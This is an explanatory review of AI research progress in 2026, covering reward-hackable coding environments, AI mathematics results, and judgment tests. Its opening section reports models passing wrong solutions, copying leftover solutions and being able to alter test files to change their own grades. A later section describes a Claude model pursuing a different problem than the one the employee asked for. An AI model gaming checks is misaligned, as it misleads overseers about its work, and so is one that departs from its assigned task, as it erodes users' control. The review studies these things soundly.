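In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked for incorrect changes that would still pass a task's tests and found them for 28 tasks. Across 134 published sets of results, AI systems scored 28.6 points higher on these tasks than on others that people had rated equally difficult, which suggests that some of the recorded successes are wrong solutions. Stricter tests written by a model are not a safe fix unless someone runs them, because 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution.

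Tests can also be too strict, and training against them then penalises correct solutions. Badertdinov and colleagues found tasks whose tests require a particular function name that isn't in the bug report, so a correct program that uses another name fails. Gemini 3 Flash solved 4% of a sample of tasks with this or similar flaws within three attempts, compared with 34% of clean tasks.

Some models copy an existing solution instead of working one out. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models did this both in training and on SWE-bench Verified, using solutions that the environment's builders had left accessible, for example in later versions of the code or installed copies of the same project. The team removed the leftover copies and protected the test files so that a model could not change its own grade. Removing every copy takes care because, as Chopra found, the lines of a fix survive in many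 later versions of a project.

A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning. In *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict what a program returns. Such tasks are easy to make because running the program gives the answer. The team generated 25,095 combinations of programs and inputs and kept 9,142 after removing failed runs and programs similar to test questions.

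The model had to give the values of the program's variables after each block of code, and it received no reward for any block after its first mistake. It averaged 82.6% on three tests, compared with 79.2% for a method that rewarded only the final answer. Its scores on mathematical tests also rose by 5.3 points, although it had no training on mathematics. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two methods also differed in how they generated attempts.

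### Fields without a cheap check

*SARL* (2026) calls the dependence on automatic checking a bottleneck in fields where the truth is ambiguous. No program can decide whether a historical explanation is right or whether a research question is worth pursuing. In other fields, the answers are clear but slow or expensive to obtain. A clinical trial can show whether a drug works, but it takes years, and a model in training may need thousands of attempts.

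Developers can use faster but less accurate substitutes. The in-house environments for Avalon-M1 include scientific research and backtesting, in which a trading strategy is run on past prices. A backtest takes seconds, but a strategy that fits past prices perfectly can still lose money next month. Similarly, a model rewarded according to ratings from experts or another model may learn to write whatever gets high ratings, whether or not it is correct. Such ratings also bring back errors that people share, which training against tests and proof checkers can avoid.

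## What AI systems have achieved in research, and what this shows about their data

In 2026, AI systems solved famous mathematical problems at a higher rate than mathematicians ever had. In the same year, the best model in one test was only slightly better than chance at identifying which of two research proposals experts preferred. These results seem to fit the idea that AI does best where answers are easy to check, since a computer can check a proof but nobody has a quick test for a good proposal. It is much harder to say how much of the success comes from training data.

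### Famous open problems

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) measures a problem's fame by how often papers mention it. Of the 100 most-mentioned open problems, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. The recent solutions include the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how evenly the prime numbers are spaced. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, proved it on 20 November with the company's internal Claude models.

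Counts like this can mislead if a problem is listed as open only because nobody noticed the solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, where 111 entries changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of the solutions were already years old. A list of the most-discussed problems is less likely to contain this error, since many people would notice a solution.

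The count also doesn't show how often AI fails. The best source for that is the batch of results OpenAI released on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to an internal model and published results on 372 of them, or about 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

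Most of the results took little human guidance or computing time. OpenAI said a single AI agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each took 1 to 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000.

A smaller test used problems from mathematicians' current research, so the answers are unlikely to have been in any training data. In June 2026, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade four AI systems' attempts at ten such problems. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that on seven of the ten problems, at least one system's attempt received a passing grade.

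### How Claude found a faster method for 3SUM

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of *n* given numbers add up to zero. For −7, 2, 5 and 9, the answer is yes, because −7 + 2 + 5 = 0. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps, and many computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of *n* places, which takes about *n*³ steps. They concluded from these two assumptions that many other problems must be hard too.

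Both assumptions are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) describes methods that take about *n*^1.9992 and *n*^2.9995 steps. These methods have no practical use as they stand. For a billion numbers, the 3SUM method reduces the number of steps by a factor of *n*^0.0008, which is only about 1.02, and its overheads are far larger. The result matters for theory because so many conclusions depended on the two exponents.

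The central step solves a problem like this one. A city has *N* people and a much smaller number of clubs, *D*. Given a list of up to *N*²/√*D* pairs of people, the task is to find how many clubs each pair has in common. One could write the memberships as two matrices of zeros and ones and multiply them, which gives the answer for every possible pair. The last column of this table shows the amount of computation when *D* = *N*^(1/18), the largest number of clubs for which the stated reduction holds.

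| Method | Operations | Cost for that *D* |
|---|---|---|
| Check each listed pair, club by club | *N*²√*D* | *N*^2.028 |
| Multiply the whole tables by a fast method | slightly more than *N*² | slightly more than *N*² |
| New method | *N*²/*D*^0.063 | *N*^1.9965 |

The new method starts from a fast multiplication algorithm Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an algebraic identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. The method leaves out the operations that contribute only to pairs not on the list. That doesn't work for most fast multiplication algorithms, but the sparse structure of Schönhage's identity makes it possible.

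Computer scientists had already found ways to convert both 3SUM and the shortest-path problem into the club problem, to argue that the club problem must be hard. Once a faster method for the club problem existed, the same conversions produced faster methods for the other two.

### What the model supplied and what people did

An Anthropic employee had asked an internal Claude model to check and improve cryptographic constructions whose security depended on a related problem. The model instead found the new algorithm, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. It worked without human input and produced 16 million tokens.

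Anthropic showed the result to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. They used known results in place of parts the model had needlessly invented, removed the algorithm's reliance on random choices, and added many missing citations. They also extended the algorithm to handle requests that arrive one at a time, worked out further consequences, and rewrote the argument so people could follow it. A Claude model then checked the finished paper's main results in Lean.

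The two researchers had come close to the idea before Claude's result, when they tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities and failed. Vassilevska Williams and a student, Shyan Akmal, had left notes on some of these attempts untouched since March 2023. Experts also knew the 1982 paper, and the previous fastest method for shortest paths used the other of its two algorithms.

Vassilevska Williams later tested whether two publicly available models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, could have finished the work. She gave each of them the old notes, Coppersmith's paper and a paper of related conjectures, told them not to use the internet, and asked them to refute the conjectures. Both succeeded within half an hour. After one more prompt, both produced, within about 45 minutes, a fast method for the club problem that was enough to refute the assumptions about 3SUM and shortest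 paths. Without the notes, each model failed in all three of its attempts to refute the conjectures.

This test provides some of the most direct evidence about what a research model needs. Both versions included the 1982 paper, so the notes probably made the difference. The publicly available models could carry out the plan but did not come up with it. The internal model succeeded without the notes, but nobody outside Anthropic knows whether this was due to different data, more training or a longer search.

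The test was small, and each model had only one attempt with the notes. Vassilevska Williams also knew by then that the conjectures were false and that Coppersmith's paper contained the right identity. In 2023, a researcher would have had to choose among many papers and might have given up after a few failures, as the two of them did.

### New ideas and combinations of old ones

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects every point in a network with the smallest total length, as when a group of towns is joined with as little cable as possible. For decades, nobody knew how to find one without random choices in time proportional to the size of the network. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method. Khanna, Putterman and Song credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Aaronson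 (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument.

In October, OpenAI and then Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about how quickly a standard logic problem gets harder as it grows. The computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon wrote simpler proofs, though with slower methods than OpenAI's, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes.

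Several AI results combine methods already in the literature. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions deeply creative in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on its major result towards the Riemann hypothesis describes its contribution as making two known methods of comparison compatible.

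OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, with a Lean certificate, and the proof seems to contain something newer. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving a large class of problems for which no fast method is known. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote on the night of the release that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reproduces the message, in which Moshkovitz also complained that the paper was impossible to read without help from AI.

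That assessment was a first reaction to a long proof, and closer study may show that the code resembles older ones. But if the assessment holds, the model did more than combine published methods. Earlier attempts by other researchers could still have helped it decide what not to try, even if none contained the answer.

### AI research

AI systems have also done research on AI. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods reduced these behaviours more than ideas from 28 experienced researchers did.

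All ten failures were measurable, so an agent could try a method, see how well it worked and adjust it. Someone had already decided that these failures mattered and how to measure them. Researchers often spend much of their time on those decisions, and the comparison doesn't test how well an agent makes them.

In another test from the same month, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had to choose the better of two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models. Two scored near the 50% expected from guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

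Even the 60% may be partly luck. A model that guessed would get at least 55 of 92 pairs right about 4% of the time, and if several models guessed, the chance that at least one would do so is higher. The drop in November is therefore weak evidence that newer models have worse judgment, but the gap between 60% and 77% is harder to explain by chance.

A weakness of the test is that its answers are experts' opinions. Nobody carried out all 184 proposals to find out which worked. If experts share a mistaken preference, a model with better judgment could lose points by disagreeing with them. Since people agreed with the labels only about three quarters of the time, a perfect score may not be a sensible goal. A test built from old proposals whose results are now known would be more informative, as long as the models had not read about those results.

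### Software

Programs that pass their tests may still be hard to maintain, break a project's conventions or solve the wrong problem. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades a model's change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

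This is a demanding standard, since human contributors also have changes rejected. The score can't show whether the model is better or worse than a professional programmer unless programmers attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. But models from the same period could already complete long and difficult programming tasks, so the score suggests that models have more trouble doing what maintainers want than passing tests.

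The search for security flaws shows a similar difference between finding something and finding something important. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that most of the extra flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used programs, are credited to AI, compared with only a small share in Firefox and Microsoft's products. Reports of severe flaws have generally risen less than reports of minor ones. Lists of flaws that attackers are known to have used have also grown much more slowly than lists of all known flaws, although attackers may need time to catch up.

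### Laboratory science

Experiments on living things take far longer to produce results. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. The company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug discovered with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well.

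The trial should show whether the drug works, but not whether human chemists would have found one as good in the same time. A fair comparison would give AI systems and human teams the same disease, budget and laboratory, then follow many drugs from each through trials. One success would not be enough, because most candidate drugs fail whoever designs them.

The ability to predict results is much quicker to test, and models have already predicted neuroscience results better than experts. But researchers also have to choose an experiment, get it to work and decide whether a strange result is a discovery or comes from a contaminated sample. The cancer replication project found that papers often leave out the details needed for this work.

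### Why the success is hard to trace to data

The results in mathematics are probably due in part to models having read more of the subject than any person could. Sauer's technique, Coppersmith's algorithm and the conversions from 3SUM came from different parts of the literature, and few people know all the parts that a given problem might need.

But access to the literature can't explain why AI systems solved so many problems in 2026. Google had trained Minerva on arXiv papers four years earlier, and Coppersmith's paper is more than 40 years old. Something else must have changed, such as how developers prepare the papers, how they train models afterwards or how long they let the models work on a problem.

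The leading developers don't disclose their training mixtures, so outsiders can't compare the data behind a successful model with the data behind its predecessor. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is about 30 times the computation used to pretrain Beam. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

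This makes it less likely that enormous training runs alone produced the results, but it doesn't show what did. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually measure how much less computation a model needs to reach the same ability. Better data, model designs and reinforcement learning all reduce the computation needed. If a developer doubled a model's efficiency by cleaning its mathematical text, an outside estimate would count the gain as algorithmic.

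The amount of computation used after training also makes it harder to tell how much training data contributed to a result. Claude's session on 3SUM produced 16 million tokens, perhaps a hundred times the length of a long novel. An older model might have found the same algorithm with enough attempts, and a newer one might have missed it if stopped after a few thousand tokens.

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s about how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a certain quantity from a table of numbers. Aaronson's first impression was that the proofs used similar techniques. If the companies worked independently, neither proof depended on data that only one of them owned, and public mathematics and similar training methods would be enough to explain both. But Anthropic released its proof first, so the news that a proof existed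 may have influenced what OpenAI released.

A proper experiment would train two copies of a strong model, removing every description of one method, such as Coppersmith's, from the data for one copy. Both would then attempt a problem that the method solves. The experiment would be very expensive, and references to a well-known method are hard to remove completely. Vassilevska Williams's test was a cheap substitute, but it changed what the models were given rather than what they had learned.

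### How well checkability explains the record

Tests and proof checkers can supply rewards during training and reject bad answers afterwards, so AI might be expected to do better the more easily a machine can check its work. As expected, AI has done best in mathematics, and its results in *TASTE* are among the worst. The two studies of AI research are the most useful comparison because they concern the same field. Agents did well when they could measure the outcome, while models did poorly when they had to judge proposals without a measured outcome.

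That comparison also counts against the rival explanation that mathematics is easier for AI than biology simply because a model can do all of it in text, without a laboratory. The proposals in *TASTE* were text as well, and the models still had trouble with them.

Other evidence fits less well with the idea that ease of checking decides which problems AI solves. A counterexample is usually much easier to check than a long general proof, so if the idea were right, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of AI's results. According to djbinder, they make up about a fifth of AI's results among the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They made up 21% of the results in OpenAI's October release.

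Checkability also doesn't explain why OpenAI's model produced publishable results on only about 9% of the problems it attempted, since a correct proof of any of the others could have been checked in the same way. It doesn't explain the timing either, because proof checkers existed for decades before AI systems began to solve famous problems. A reliable check may be necessary for this kind of success, or at least very helpful, but a model still has to produce a correct idea.

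The neuroscience result is a clearer exception. No program can confirm how an experiment will turn out, yet the models predicted results better than the experts did. What they had learned from published text seems to explain this better than rewards for correct answers do.

Claude's work on 3SUM is a more awkward case because, although the final algorithm was easy to check, the employee had asked for something else. Claude had to notice that it could attack the problem underlying the cryptography instead of improving the constructions, which takes some of the judgment that *TASTE* is meant to measure. The change of direction may have been a small step, since breaking an assumption is a natural way to test a construction that depends on it, but it led to a result that two experts in the field had missed.
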